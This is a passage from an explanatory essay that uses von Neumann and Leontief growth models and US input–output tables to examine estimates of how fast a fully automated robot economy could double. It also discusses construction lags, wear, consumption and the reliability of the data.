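Substituting for *p* gives 0.77 = 1.6*r*, so the interest rate is also 0.48, and power costs 1.06 machines per unit. Of that, 0.10 covers the machines used up and 0.96 is interest, because producing power ties up a lot of capital that could otherwise be making machines.

The same equations show where an improvement would help most.

| Change to the recipes | Surplus per machine made | Machines in place | *g*, per year | Doubling time |
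|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 1.6 | 0.48 | 1.44 years |
| Power plants need half the capital | 0.77 | 1.3 | 0.59 | 1.17 years |
| Machine factories need half the capital | 0.77 | 1.1 | 0.70 | 0.99 years |
| Making a machine takes half the power | 0.785 | 1.3 | 0.60 | 1.15 years |
| Making a machine uses up half as many machines | 0.87 | 1.6 | 0.54 | 1.27 years |

Halving the capital of the machine factories has a larger effect than halving the capital of the power plants. A unit of power needs twice as much capital as a unit of machine output, but each machine takes only 0.3 units of power, so power plants hold only 0.6 of the 1.6 machines in place. Saving power helps slightly more than reducing the capital of the power plants, because it also reduces the number of machines that the plants use up.

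Counting only the machine factories would give a surplus of 0.8 on a stock of 1 and a doubling time of ten months. This estimate is wrong because it leaves out part of what the loop must make.

The example assumes that new machines start work immediately. In von Neumann's original model, with year-long processes, a machine factory would need its power and parts at the start of the year and deliver its output at the end. The same recipes then give α = 1.37 and a doubling time of 2.2 years. With month-long processes, the doubling time is 1.5 years, close to the continuous result. The length of the period affects the growth rate because it acts as a delay, and real construction lags need a separate correction.

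### From two goods to hundreds

With hundreds of industries, it is easier to use the form that comes from the work of the economist Wassily Leontief, who compiled early input–output tables for the United States. It assumes that each industry makes a single good by a single method. Let *q* be the list of outputs, F the table of goods used up per unit of output, and S the table of capital stock per unit of output. Then

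*q* = F*q* + *g*S*q*.

Output replaces what production uses up, and everything else expands the stock. This is the example's machine equation, written for all goods at once.

Before asking how fast such an economy can grow, it makes sense to check that it has any surplus. David Hawkins and Herbert Simon published the test in 1949. In a two-good economy, each good must use up less than one unit of itself, and the product of what remains must exceed the product of the cross-uses. Here,

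(1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0) − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.77,

which is positive. In general, the matrix I − F, where I is the identity matrix, must have a positive determinant for the first good alone, for the first two goods together, and so on up to the whole table. The economic meaning is that making a unit of any good must use up less than one unit of that good, counting all indirect uses. If a unit of power used up 2.7 machines instead of 0.1, the result would be 0.8 − 0.81, and the economy would run down its machines no matter how little capital it needed. Von Neumann's version allows for this case too, with an expansion factor below 1.

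If the economy passes the test, the balance becomes

(I − F)⁻¹S *q* = (1/*g*) *q*.

Multiplying the list of outputs by this matrix scales every output by the same factor, 1/*g*, so the list is an eigenvector of the matrix and 1/*g* is the corresponding eigenvalue. A table of 400 industries has 400 eigenvalues, but nearly all of them correspond to negative or complex outputs, which no real economy can have. The Perron–Frobenius theorem identifies the right one. *Lectures on Game Theory, Markov Chains, and Related Topics* (Thompson 1958) states the theorem for non-negative matrices that have only positive entries when raised to some power. Such a matrix has one positive eigenvalue that exceeds all the others in absolute value, and the corresponding outputs are all positive.

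In the example, the largest eigenvalue is 1.6/0.77, or 2.08 years. This is the payback time of the whole economy, counting only its surplus output. The price equations give the same eigenvalue, which also shows that the growth rate equals the interest rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* applies this kind of calculation to US tables with 398 sectors.

### Economies with more than one growth rate

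Von Neumann got a unique growth rate by assuming that every process uses or makes at least a little of every good, which prevents the economy from splitting into disconnected parts. Under this assumption, a bakery would have to use or make some tungsten. He considered the restriction mild because the amounts can be arbitrarily small.

*A Generalization of the von Neumann Model of an Expanding Economy* (Thompson, Kemeny and Morgenstern, 1956) gives more realistic conditions. At least one process must make each good, every process must use at least one input, and total output must have a positive value (QuantEcon, *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*). The last condition rules out solutions in which the economy makes only free goods.

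Under these conditions, an economy can have several growth rates, though only finitely many. Hamburger and colleagues note that this happens when part of the economy can supply all its own inputs, and give the example of a part that produces only rabbits. Suppose rabbits living on unlimited grass grow at a rate of 4 per year, doubling about every two months, alongside the machines and power that grow at 0.48. There are then two equilibria. In one, the interest rate is 4, only rabbits have a price, and nobody makes machines because no machine factory could pay that much interest. In the other, the interest rate is 0.48 and rabbits are free. A program that searches for the maximum growth rate will return 4, which Hamburger and colleagues call the "rabbit rate", so an analyst has to check which goods the fastest solution contains.

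Growth rates also depend on which good needs the other. If machine factories used rabbits, machines and rabbits could each keep their own growth rate, because the rabbits could outgrow any demand. But if every rabbit needed a hutch with one machine-made hinge, rabbits could grow no faster than 0.48 in the long run, however small the hinge. Von Neumann's tiny amounts therefore matter more than he suggested, because a trace of a slow good can determine the growth rate of a fast one. A machine economy that imports its chips is limited in the same way by the growth of its chip supply. Restaurants, however, can grow slowly without holding the machines back, because they use machines but supply nothing that an economy without workers would need.

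### Workers, robots and the condition for growth without people

Von Neumann's strangest assumption is that the economy can expand its workforce without limit. Workers appear in the tables only through the necessities they consume. Kurz and Salvadori (2004), in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, compare this with classical economists such as David Ricardo, who treated labour as a kind of producible good. In the simplest version of that view, any number of workers is available at a fixed real wage, and population adjusts to the demand for labour.

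This assumption about labour fails badly for people at high growth rates. An economy that doubled every 1.44 years would need about 15,000 times as many workers after 20 years, roughly the time it takes to raise and educate one. The assumption describes robots fairly well, because a robot's necessities are power and spare parts, its price is the cost of making it, and a factory can make as many as customers order. Zalai (2004), in *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium*, recalls that the economist Tjalling Koopmans called von Neumann's paper influential but "not very good economics". Kurz and Salvadori reject that judgement.

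Robots must still be productive enough at making robots. *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2021) gives a precise condition. In its model, machines and "tasks" together produce everything except raw human labour, and either people or robots can do the tasks. Robots can replicate themselves if one unit of robot services would cost less than one unit of robot services to make, with robots doing all the tasks and machines almost free.

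In their worked example, robots do each task with productivity ν, where 1 would mean parity with people. Output of robot services depends on machines *k* and tasks λ according to

*y* = 1 / (½ · 1/*k* + ½ · 1/λ).

When machines are extremely plentiful, the term with *k* vanishes and *y* = 2λ. One unit of robot services does ν tasks, so it yields 2ν units of new robot services, which is more than 1 only if ν is more than ½. Below that threshold, robots don't pay for themselves at any wage, people do all the work, and growth per person from accumulation alone eventually stops, as it did in the machine shop with ten machinists. The threshold depends on how easily machines can substitute for tasks. If the elasticity of substitution is 1 or more, any positive ν is enough.

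Replication alone doesn't guarantee growth, because it could be too slow to keep up with wear. Ray and Mookherjee therefore add a second condition. Some households must be patient enough that the return on capital persuades them to keep investing. The return in question is the one that a fully automated economy would earn, which is its interest factor in von Neumann's sense and thus also its maximum expansion factor. In the example, robots as good as people (ν = 1) let each machine yield about 0.21 new machines per period. If a tenth of the machines wears out, the stock can grow by 11%. At ν = 0.6 robots still pass the replication test, but each machine yields less than 0.05 new ones, and the automated economy shrinks. (The paper's printed cost of a machine in this example is half the correct value, which doesn't affect the threshold of ½.)

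When both conditions hold, Ray and Mookherjee prove that income per person grows without bound even if technology never improves. If people also keep spending roughly fixed shares of their income on each good as they get richer, labour's share of income falls towards zero, although wages may still rise. Ray and Mookherjee assume that robots can do every task at some level of productivity, so their theorem does not establish whether AI will make full automation possible.

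### Scale, methods and natural resources

Von Neumann also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the inputs give twice the output. This is wrong for a small seed factory, which may need a whole acid plant or steel mill before it can make anything. It is more reasonable for an economy that already has hundreds of steel mills and is building hundreds more. Even in that economy, larger plants are often cheaper per ton, while crowding or longer transport routes can raise costs, so *g* might rise or fall as the economy grows.

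The model also fixes the list of processes, so the economy can use the best known methods but can't develop new ones. Adding a process to the list can't lower the maximum growth rate, since it can go unused. A table with one recipe per industry therefore tends to understate how fast an economy with a choice of methods could grow. This holds only if the recipes work without people, and real tables describe factories that use human workers.

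The most serious problem is that von Neumann's economy uses natural resources such as land and ore but never runs short of them. Kurz and Salvadori quote Ricardo's remark that profits would never fall if a country could add fresh fertile land each time it added capital. As real deposits get poorer, the recipes change. If poorer ore doubled both the power needed to make a machine and the number of machines used up, the surplus in the example would fall to 0.54, the machines in place would rise to 2.2, and *g* would drop to 0.25. The doubling time would almost double, to 2.8 years. The model can handle this if someone solves it again with new recipes at each scale, but those recipes have to come from geology and engineering.

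A resource in completely fixed supply, such as land, limits growth more severely. Each process returns only as much of it as it uses, so if nothing can replace the resource, the expansion factor cannot exceed 1 and the long-run growth rate is zero. An economy that starts small can still grow quickly for a while. If it uses a thousandth of the available land at first, it can double about ten times before the land runs out, which would take a little over 14 years at 1.44 years per doubling.

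## Taking the recipes from national input–output tables

Von Neumann's model needs a recipe for every good. National input–output tables come close to providing this for whole industries, with a column for each industry listing what it buys. Binder explains that the US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the answers into tables. This takes so long that the latest full set covers 2017.

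Leontief developed the method in the 1930s to study how industries depend on each other. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and by Binder's account he came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union. But the steel forecast mainly supports the accuracy of the figures on current purchases. A maximum growth rate also depends on how much capital each industry needs, which is harder to measure.

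Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts these data into von Neumann's equation. It uses 398 of the 402 industries in the 2017 tables and assumes a closed economy that makes everything with 2017 methods, except that machines do all the work.

### Building the three tables

The equation for many goods used a single table for everything that production uses up. Binder splits that table in two, so the balance becomes

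*q* = C*q* + W*q* + *g*S*q*,

where *q* and S are the outputs and the capital table as before, C holds the current inputs per dollar of output, and W holds the replacements for worn-out capital. Each table has 398 rows and 398 columns.

C comes almost directly from the published data. If the car industry sold $100 billion of cars and bought $6 billion of steel (invented figures), the entry for steel in the car column is 0.06. Wages don't appear in C because they count as part of an industry's value added, not as a purchase from another industry. Solving the equation with C as it stands therefore gives the growth rate if labour were free.

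Binder builds S in two steps. He first takes the value of each industry's equipment and structures from BEA's fixed-asset accounts and divides it by the industry's output to get its capital per dollar of output. He then uses a second set of accounts to break that capital down into about 60 types, such as trucks, computers and warehouses, and assigns each type to the industry that makes it. If an industry needs $1.20 of capital per dollar of yearly output and a tenth of that capital is trucks, the truck entry in its column of S is 0.12. Where the accounts don't break down an industry's capital, he uses the average mix for the whole economy.

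Each entry in W is the corresponding entry in S multiplied by a yearly rate of wear, with separate rates for equipment and structures in each industry. If the trucks wear out at 15% a year, the industry must buy 1.8 cents of new trucks per dollar of output to maintain its fleet. Separate rates matter because utilities, which own mostly long-lived plants and power lines, lose about 3% of their capital a year, while electronics makers lose more than 15%.

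Private accounts leave out the roads and water mains that private industry relies on. Binder adds $4.9 trillion of highways and streets, which he divides among industries according to how much transport they buy. He also adds $1.5 trillion of water and sewage systems, which he allocates among industries by their use of utilities, and $0.7 trillion of publicly owned power companies, which he assigns to the utilities sector. Total capital rises from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. This correction is sensible because the loop's trucks need roads.

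### Replacing the workers

Labour won't be free, so Binder adds two more sectors, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. An industry that needs physical work buys robots and owns them as capital. It buys computing as a service, both to control the robots and to replace its office staff.

A robot body costs $30,000 in the central case. It works almost all of the 8,760 hours in a year, compared with roughly 2,000 for a person, so Binder counts it as about four full-time workers who cost $70,000 each. Replacing each dollar of yearly wages for physical work therefore takes about 10 cents of robots.

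For the computing, Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips provides about 30 times that and runs day and night, so it replaces about 130 workers. The server and its share of the data centre cost $425,000. Binder says it pays for itself in about a week, but his figures give about two and a half weeks.

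For example, a factory might have a payroll of $1 million, of which $700,000 pays for physical work. It would need two or three robots, worth about $75,000, plus roughly $15,000 a year of computing and $1,000 a year of electricity for the robots.

Binder builds recipes for the new sectors from those of existing industries. The robot recipe is 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. He gives robot makers the same capital per dollar of output as car makers. The data centres use the recipe of today's data-processing firms, with electricity raised from 0.8% to 3.8% of revenue. He takes the physical share of an industry's work to be the share of its employees in production and nonsupervisory jobs. That probably overcounts the robots, since many nonsupervisory employees work at desks.

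### Growth rates at four levels of utilization

The estimate depends heavily on utilization, which is a plant's actual output as a share of what its equipment could produce. Binder starts from actual output and considers three higher levels, taken mostly from a Census Bureau survey of factories. At full production, a plant has no idle machines during its existing shifts. At emergency utilization, it runs around the clock, as in wartime, but still stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. At the theoretical maximum, it runs 168 hours a week without stopping.

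If a plant doubles its output without new equipment, its capital per dollar of output halves. Binder therefore divides each industry's entries in S by the factor by which its output increases. C stays unchanged, because a ton of steel takes the same amount of ore however many hours the mill runs.

| Utilization | Free labour | Central costs | Tenfold costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
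| Full production | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.82 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

The figures are annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets. They assume that the economy reinvests everything and new capital starts producing at once. Binder's headline doubling time of 1.2 years comes from the emergency row after he allows for delays and for costlier mining and energy, so it matches the current-utilization figure only by coincidence.

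He expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between the last two rows. That seems reasonable for factories, which robots could maintain faster than human crews can. But the gain at 168 hours depends partly on construction, where he starts from a 40-hour week, so excavators and cranes would have to do about four times their current work.

The current-utilization row understates labour costs, because a robot can do the work of four people only if its workplace stays open day and night. In a plant that runs 50 hours a week, it would replace little more than one. Quadrupling the labour costs in that row would reduce the growth rate from 0.56 to about 0.45, by interpolation between the central and tenfold columns. The true effect should be smaller, because plants with different hours can share data centres.

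These rates are higher than the 0.48 from US manufacturing alone, even though Binder also counts suppliers and wear. Two differences probably explain most of the gap. He leaves out software, research and other intellectual property, which inflated the capital total in the manufacturing estimate. His economy also makes few drugs and other chemicals, and concentrates on industries that need less capital.

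### If robots cost more or do less

In Binder's table, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips reduces the growth rate by about 40% and lengthens the doubling time at current utilization from 1.2 years to 2.1. This doesn't support his claim that even such an increase would not affect growth significantly, though he may mean that the economy would still grow extremely fast by historical standards.

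The payback time of the whole economy can be calculated from the table as 1/*g*. At current utilization, it is 1.64 years with free labour, 1.79 with central costs and 3.03 with tenfold costs. Robots and computing thus add about 0.15 years at central costs and nearly ten times as much at tenfold costs. As a rough extrapolation, hundredfold costs would add about 14 years, and the economy would take 11 years to double.

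A factor of ten is a generous allowance for robot bodies. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the cost of today's humanoids, which are built in low volumes with much custom engineering, in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the tenfold case is roughly today's price. The same case also fits a $100,000 robot that works at a third of human speed. Industries could also use cheaper specialised machines, such as self-driving trucks instead of humanoid drivers.

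Computing is less certain, because Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude and a factor of ten covers only part of it. When a reader brought up the supply of chips in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder replied that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, but he would not expect them to last because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

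A cost multiplier cannot account for work that robots cannot do at all. The calculation also assumes that the same robot body can replace a welder, an electrician and a miner with equal savings, and the payroll data are not enough to test this assumption.

### What the growing economy consists of

Solving the equation also gives the proportions in which the economy grows. Binder reports these shares of output for the central case:

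| Sector | Share today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Most of a "robot economy" would therefore be building sites, machine works and foundries. The sectors in the table make up 64% of output, and the rest is other inputs they need, such as power, transport and chemicals. Robots make up a small share because each one replaces so much labour relative to its price. Binder warns against taking the percentages literally, since they are based on current prices, which would shift as the economy changed.

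The shares also show which data matter most. Machinery makes up about 1% of the US economy, so an error in its recipe would hardly affect most uses of the tables, but its share of the machine economy is 16 times as large. Construction is the largest sector and perhaps the one that automation would change most, so the results depend heavily on Binder's assumption about how many robots would replace its workers.

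### The same calculation for 18 countries

To check whether the United States has unusually favourable industries, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using 2018 data for 45 sectors. Sixteen have growth rates between 0.39 per year (Germany) and 0.68 (France). Their average is 0.54, which means a doubling time of 1.3 years.

He excludes the other two, Ireland and the United Kingdom. Ireland's rate of 1.14 is too high because multinational companies report profits there that they earn with factories elsewhere. He attributes the United Kingdom's rate of 0.92 to faulty capital data. Both exclusions seem justified, but he could spot these errors only because they were large. A smaller error in another country's capital data would look like an ordinary difference between economies.

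The US rate is 0.54 in this comparison, but 0.61 when calculated with 398 sectors. Binder attributes the difference to the comparison's broader sectors, which average together industries with high and low capital needs. He expects finer tables to raise the typical country's rate to about 0.6, but this extrapolates from the US alone, and the two US calculations also use different capital data.

The gap between Germany and France is more informative. The two countries use similar technology, yet Germany would take 1.8 years to double and France one year. Part of the gap may come from the way statisticians measure capital. Most use the perpetual inventory method, adding up past investment and subtracting estimated wear rather than counting machines. Pionnier, Zinni and Baret (2022) replicate BEA's version for the US private sector and test how sensitive measures of capital are to the assumed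 depreciation rates and the initial stock. If countries make different assumptions about how long a machine lasts, they can assign different values to identical factories.

So the comparison is good evidence that the US result isn't peculiar to US industry, but it can't reveal errors that all 18 countries share.

### Can dollars stand in for tons?

The tables record inputs in dollars, not in physical units such as tons of steel. They can still serve as recipes, because a dollar's worth of steel at 2017 prices is a fixed amount of steel. In the earlier two-good example, making a machine takes 0.3 units of power, and each unit of power needs two machines in place. If a unit of power costs $2 and a machine $1, the entries become $0.60 of power per machine and one machine per dollar of power. In either set of units, each machine made per year requires 0.6 machines in power plants, so the growth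 rate is the same. It would also stay the same if prices later changed, as long as the physical recipes did not.

The argument fails when one category covers different goods or when buyers pay different prices. A dollar of "machinery" might buy part of a lathe or part of a combine harvester, which could take different amounts of capital to make. Binder thinks the categories are detailed enough to track physical quantities closely, which is plausible for the current inputs because they are divided into 398 sectors.

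The capital accounts are much coarser. They cover only about 70 industries, so each detailed sector gets the capital needs of its broad industry. A chip factory is therefore assigned the same capital per dollar of output as a plant that assembles computers, although it almost certainly needs far more. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepts that he could be missing a semiconductor bottleneck because chips are grouped into a larger sector. The effect on the maximum growth rate is probably modest. If electronics holds about the same share of capital as of output, doubling its capital needs would lower the growth rate by around 6%.

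Errors in capital data matter more here than in ordinary forecasting because growth is faster. With a single good, the growth rate *g* is (1 − F)/S, where F is the amount used up and S the capital needed per unit of output. An error in S then changes the result *g* times as much as an equal error in F. Kogelschatz, in *Bounds and Sensitivity of Growth Rates in an Input Output-Model with Consumption*, discusses a formula by the economist András Bródy that extends this to many goods. At a growth rate of 3% per year, an error in current inputs has about 30 times the effect of an equal error in capital, which Bródy found reassuring because capital is hard to measure. At 60% per year, the factor is less than two. Kogelschatz adds that capital tables are "hardly available, not even for Germany".

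### Old machines and new ones

The tables describe the average plant of 2017, but a machine economy that doubles every year would consist almost entirely of new plants. Gittleman, ten Raa and Wolff describe a "vintage effect", in which new capital produces more than old capital per inflation-adjusted dollar spent. If this effect holds, the tables understate how fast new plants could grow. The tables also reflect a particular country's wages. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that the free-labour growth rate has more than halved since 1947, as US industry replaced workers with machines.

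Another effect of age works in the opposite direction and could be large. BEA's figures give the value of capital net of depreciation. Suppose a lathe costs $100,000, loses value evenly over 20 years and cuts metal at full speed until it fails. A shop with lathes of all ages has, on average, $50,000 of capital per lathe. A table built from that shop's figures would imply that $50,000 buys the output of one lathe, but adding a new lathe costs $100,000.

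If all capital behaved like this, the current free-labour rate of 0.61 would fall to about 0.35, and the doubling time would rise from 1.1 to 2 years. This calculation already allows for a young stock having few machines to replace. If machines lose productive capacity as fast as they lose value, there is no error. Real equipment falls between these two cases, because old machines break down more often but rarely work at half speed.

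Binder notes that much of measured depreciation is obsolescence, which a model with fixed technology should leave out. Leaving it out would lower the figures in the wear table and raise the growth rate. But a machine that has lost value only through obsolescence can still produce as much as before, so net values understate the cost of new capacity.

### What the tables leave out

US industry imports many of its parts. The purchase tables count these together with domestic goods, so Binder's closed economy must make them with US recipes. If a factory imports a motor for $10 that a US maker would sell for $15, the recipe should count the motor at $15. A machine economy could copy the foreign factory instead, but that factory's recipe is not in the US tables. Asked about China in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder wrote that he had found no reliable data but would expect somewhat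 faster growth there, because Chinese production uses more labour.

S includes equipment and structures but not inventories, and a growing economy needs growing stocks of steel, spare parts and half-finished machines. In the two-good example, holding one month's output of machines in stock would lower the growth rate from 0.48 to 0.46. Binder's later allowance for delays already covers some of the time goods spend in stock, so adding the full effect of inventories would count that time twice.

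Land is missing too, so the limit that a fixed resource sets on growth doesn't appear in the results.

Leaving out intellectual property is easier to defend, but the calculation also assumes that the AI running each new plant has all the knowledge of experienced staff, including what they never wrote down. If each new chip factory had to rediscover some of that knowledge, its equipment would produce less in the first months than the tables imply.

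### Who has checked the calculation

The detailed results come from a series of forum posts rather than a peer-reviewed paper. Binder thanks the AI model Claude for help with all aspects of the project, and he says the appendices, which explain how he built the tables, were written with heavy AI assistance and are less polished than the main text. On 9 May 2026 he revised the robot and computing sectors to make them more realistic, which moderately lowered the growth rates. He has a doctorate in physics and works on biosecurity, according to Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*. The data work deserves more caution than a refereed study would, though the equation is standard and none of this makes the results wrong.

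No input–output economist appears to have published a replication of Binder's work or a reply to it. Kogelschatz's paper analyses the same kind of equation but does not discuss Binder's figures. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate. Their conclusion supports the mechanism but not a doubling time of one year.

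The similar estimate by Davidson and Hadshar is not fully independent either, because it also uses US data on output and capital, and Davidson commented on Binder's work. A better check would compare the capital table with the cost and output of recently built plants. It would best start with construction, machinery and the two metal industries, which make up half of the growing economy's output.

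## Correcting for delays, wear, consumption and new methods

The central growth rate at emergency utilization is 0.79 per year if new capital starts work at once, nobody consumes anything and every plant keeps using 2017 methods. Delays and consumption lower the rate, and better methods raise it. The rate already accounts for wear, but that allowance may need adjusting.

### How construction lags slow growth

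A construction lag is the delay between committing materials to new capital and that capital starting to produce. In the one-good model, let *a* now stand for the growth rate without any delay, after wear. With a lag of *L* years, the capital that starts work today comes from what the economy produced *L* years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of e^(−*gL*). So

*g* = *a* e^(−*gL*).

Since *g* is on both sides, the simplest way to solve the equation is to guess a value for *g*, calculate the right side, and use the result as the next guess. The two-good economy of machines and power has *a* = 0.48. With a half-year lag, a first guess of 0.48 gives 0.38. Using 0.38 gives 0.40, and further rounds settle just below 0.40. A two-year lag gives 0.28. The doubling time rises from 1.44 years without a lag to 1.75 years with the half-year lag and 2.5 years with the two-year lag.

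The same lag hurts a fast-growing economy more because its interest rate is higher. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that at today's rate of about 5%, waiting two years adds about 10% to the cost of capital. In an economy that grows at 0.8 per year, the interest rate is also 0.8, so steel that sits in an unfinished building for two years costs five times its original price by the time the building opens.

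| Growth rate without delay | With a half-year lag | With a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.049 (2% lower) | 0.046 (9% lower) |
| 0.48 | 0.40 (18% lower) | 0.28 (42% lower) |
| 2 | 1.13 (43% lower) | 0.60 (70% lower) |

When the lag is long compared with the doubling time, better machines increase growth only modestly. With a two-year lag, doubling *a* from 2 to 4 raises *g* from 0.60 to 0.80.

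Binder applies this correction to his full set of industries, with one lag for structures and another for equipment. A half-year lag on structures alone lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.68, and a two-year lag lowers it to 0.49. A half-year lag on both structures and equipment lowers it to 0.58. The one-good formula gives 0.59 for the same case, so it is a good shortcut when all goods have similar lags.

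### How long building takes

According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, most factories take one to two years to build, but with the best current practice a large one takes about six months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Standard machinery arrives within weeks, but some specialised equipment takes more than a year.

Binder sets the lag in the formula at half the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually. In a factory that takes a year to build, the foundations sit unused for almost the whole year, while the last machines sit unused for hardly any time. Half is slightly too low for long projects, because the earliest materials accumulate the most interest. For a two-year project in an economy that grows at 0.6 per year, the rule understates the cost of capital by about 6%. Time spent testing and starting up a finished plant counts in full, because all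 the capital has been committed but isn't yet producing anything. Binder's later, more detailed estimates add this time for industries such as metals, chemicals and chips.

Delivery times can also overstate how long production takes. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers may wait years for one because manufacturers have a backlog. Binder counts only the three months, which is right for balanced growth, where transformer factories expand along with everything else, but a real build-out would have to start with today's backlogs. Permits need not add much to the lag if owners apply early, because the lag begins only when they commit materials.

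Binder's standard case has average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures. By the half rule, a six-month lag means construction takes a year, which is at the fast end of what is normal today. He thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish in three to six months, but that would add only about 0.04 to the growth rate. A larger risk is that important plants take much longer than a year. If a typical structure took four years to build, its lag would be two years and the economy would double in about 17 months instead of 10 or 11, even with no delay on equipment.

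### How much to subtract for wear

Binder's yearly rates of wear come from the BEA, which estimates them from the ages at which firms retire their assets. In his model, a lathe that runs day and night therefore loses value no faster than one that runs a single shift.

This is reasonable for buildings and pipelines, which deteriorate mostly from rust and weathering, but machines with moving parts wear out roughly in proportion to use. Binder calculates that if all wear increased with output, growth would be about 0.025 per year lower at emergency utilization and 0.09 per year lower if plants ran 168 hours a week. The true correction is probably smaller because structures make up much of the stock.

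Fast growth also makes replacement easier. Suppose every machine lasts exactly ten years. If the economy grows at 0.59 per year, output was about 1/365 of its present level when the machines now failing were built, so replacing them takes only 0.3% of the machines made today. Binder's model leaves out this effect because it removes the same percentage of the stock whatever its age. For equipment that works well until it fails, the model therefore subtracts too much for wear, which offsets some of the error from heavier use.

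### How consumption lowers the growth rate

All the figures so far are for an economy that reinvests its whole surplus. Without delays, reinvesting half the surplus would halve the growth rate. Binder gives the example of an economy that reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months. That implies a doubling time of ten months with full reinvestment, which fits his figures before he corrects for lags and costlier materials. With those corrections, the maximum growth rate is 0.59 per year, and reinvesting half gives about 0.32, or a doubling time of 2.2 years. The rate is slightly more than half the maximum because delays reduce the growth rate by a smaller proportion when growth is slower.

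How much would people choose to reinvest? Economists often answer with the Ramsey rule, which describes a planner who weighs consumption now against consumption later:

*g* = (*g*\* − ρ) / η.

Here *g*\* is the maximum growth rate, and ρ is the yearly rate at which the planner discounts the future, for instance because a disaster might prevent anyone from enjoying it. The parameter η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. Investing a dollar earns *g*\* a year, while the value of a future dollar falls by ρ a year through discounting and by η*g* because people will be richer. The planner is investing the right amount when the two rates are equal, so *g*\* = ρ + η*g*, which rearranges to the rule.

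Binder's illustration lowers the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.32, and his results fit η = 1.5 and ρ = 0.1. That ρ is unusually high, but he argues that rapid AI-driven growth might bring political instability or a real chance of catastrophe. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts most estimates of η between 1 and 2, and cites Drupp and colleagues' survey of more than 200 economists, whose average answer was 1.35. The economy would double in 1.2 years with η = 1 and ρ = 0.02, which give a growth rate of 0.57, and in 2.8 years with η = 2 and ρ = 0.1.

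The rule is better at describing what a patient planner should do than at predicting what people will do. At η = 1 and ρ = 0.02, the planner consumes only about 3% of the surplus, and no country consumes so little. If the owners of a machine economy reinvested 5% of the surplus, it would grow at about 3.5% a year and take 20 years to double. Consumption is therefore the only correction in this section that could prevent very fast growth by itself.

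Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* instead holds total consumption fixed. Consumption then slows growth at first but matters less as the economy gets larger. If people initially consumed half the surplus of an economy with a maximum growth rate of 0.59 per year, and never increased that amount, the first doubling would take 1.9 years (ignoring any further effect of delays). The next would take 1.4 years and the one after that 1.3. But it is hard to see why people would keep their consumption constant while output kept doubling.

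### Would competition keep savings high?

Binder expects competition to push reinvestment well above half. Suppose two countries start at the same size with a maximum growth rate of 0.8 per year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first has about twice the production of the second. In an interview with Forethought, he argues that this makes restraint in reinvestment unstable.

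The argument is sound as a claim about averages. Suppose two groups own equal shares of an economy with a maximum growth rate of 0.59 per year, and one reinvests its whole surplus while the other reinvests half. After five years, the first group owns about 80% of the capital without having threatened anyone, and the economy as a whole reinvests about 90% of its surplus, up from 75%.

The competition argument is less convincing as a claim that owners would have to reinvest. Competition can force a firm to use efficient methods, because otherwise its costs will be too high, but it doesn't force shareholders to reinvest their dividends. Shareholders who spend their dividends become poorer relative to those who reinvest, but their factories stay in business. Governments can also tax the heaviest investors and give the money to people who will spend it. Competition therefore makes high savings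 likely only if some large owners want to keep reinvesting for years and governments let them. A doubling time of about two years seems a reasonable central case, though faster growth seems somewhat more likely than one would estimate from the Ramsey figure alone.

### Removing what production needs only for people

The remaining corrections raise the growth rate. Firms chose today's methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low, and neither would be true in the machine economy. Binder estimates the effect of changing methods relative to a new baseline of 0.68 per year. This baseline includes a separate lag for each industry, with no time for permits and with construction as fast as the best current examples. It does not include costlier mining and energy.

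The simplest change is to stop buying things that only human workers need. An input–output table counts a mining company's staff lunches, head office and payroll software as inputs to ore. Removing such items raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Most of the saving in capital comes from office and commercial buildings, and most of the saving in purchases comes from office rent, followed by management and administrative services. Binder also takes 10% off the cost of vehicles and process buildings, because robots don't need driver's cabs, locker rooms or parking.

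He is rightly more confident in this correction than in the other changes of method, because offices are unnecessary if machines do all the work. The 10% figure and the treatment of law, accounting and consulting are weaker. An automated firm would still need some of these services to audit its accounts and plan its investments, and he describes his estimate of the amount as crude.

### Cheap equipment that doesn't last

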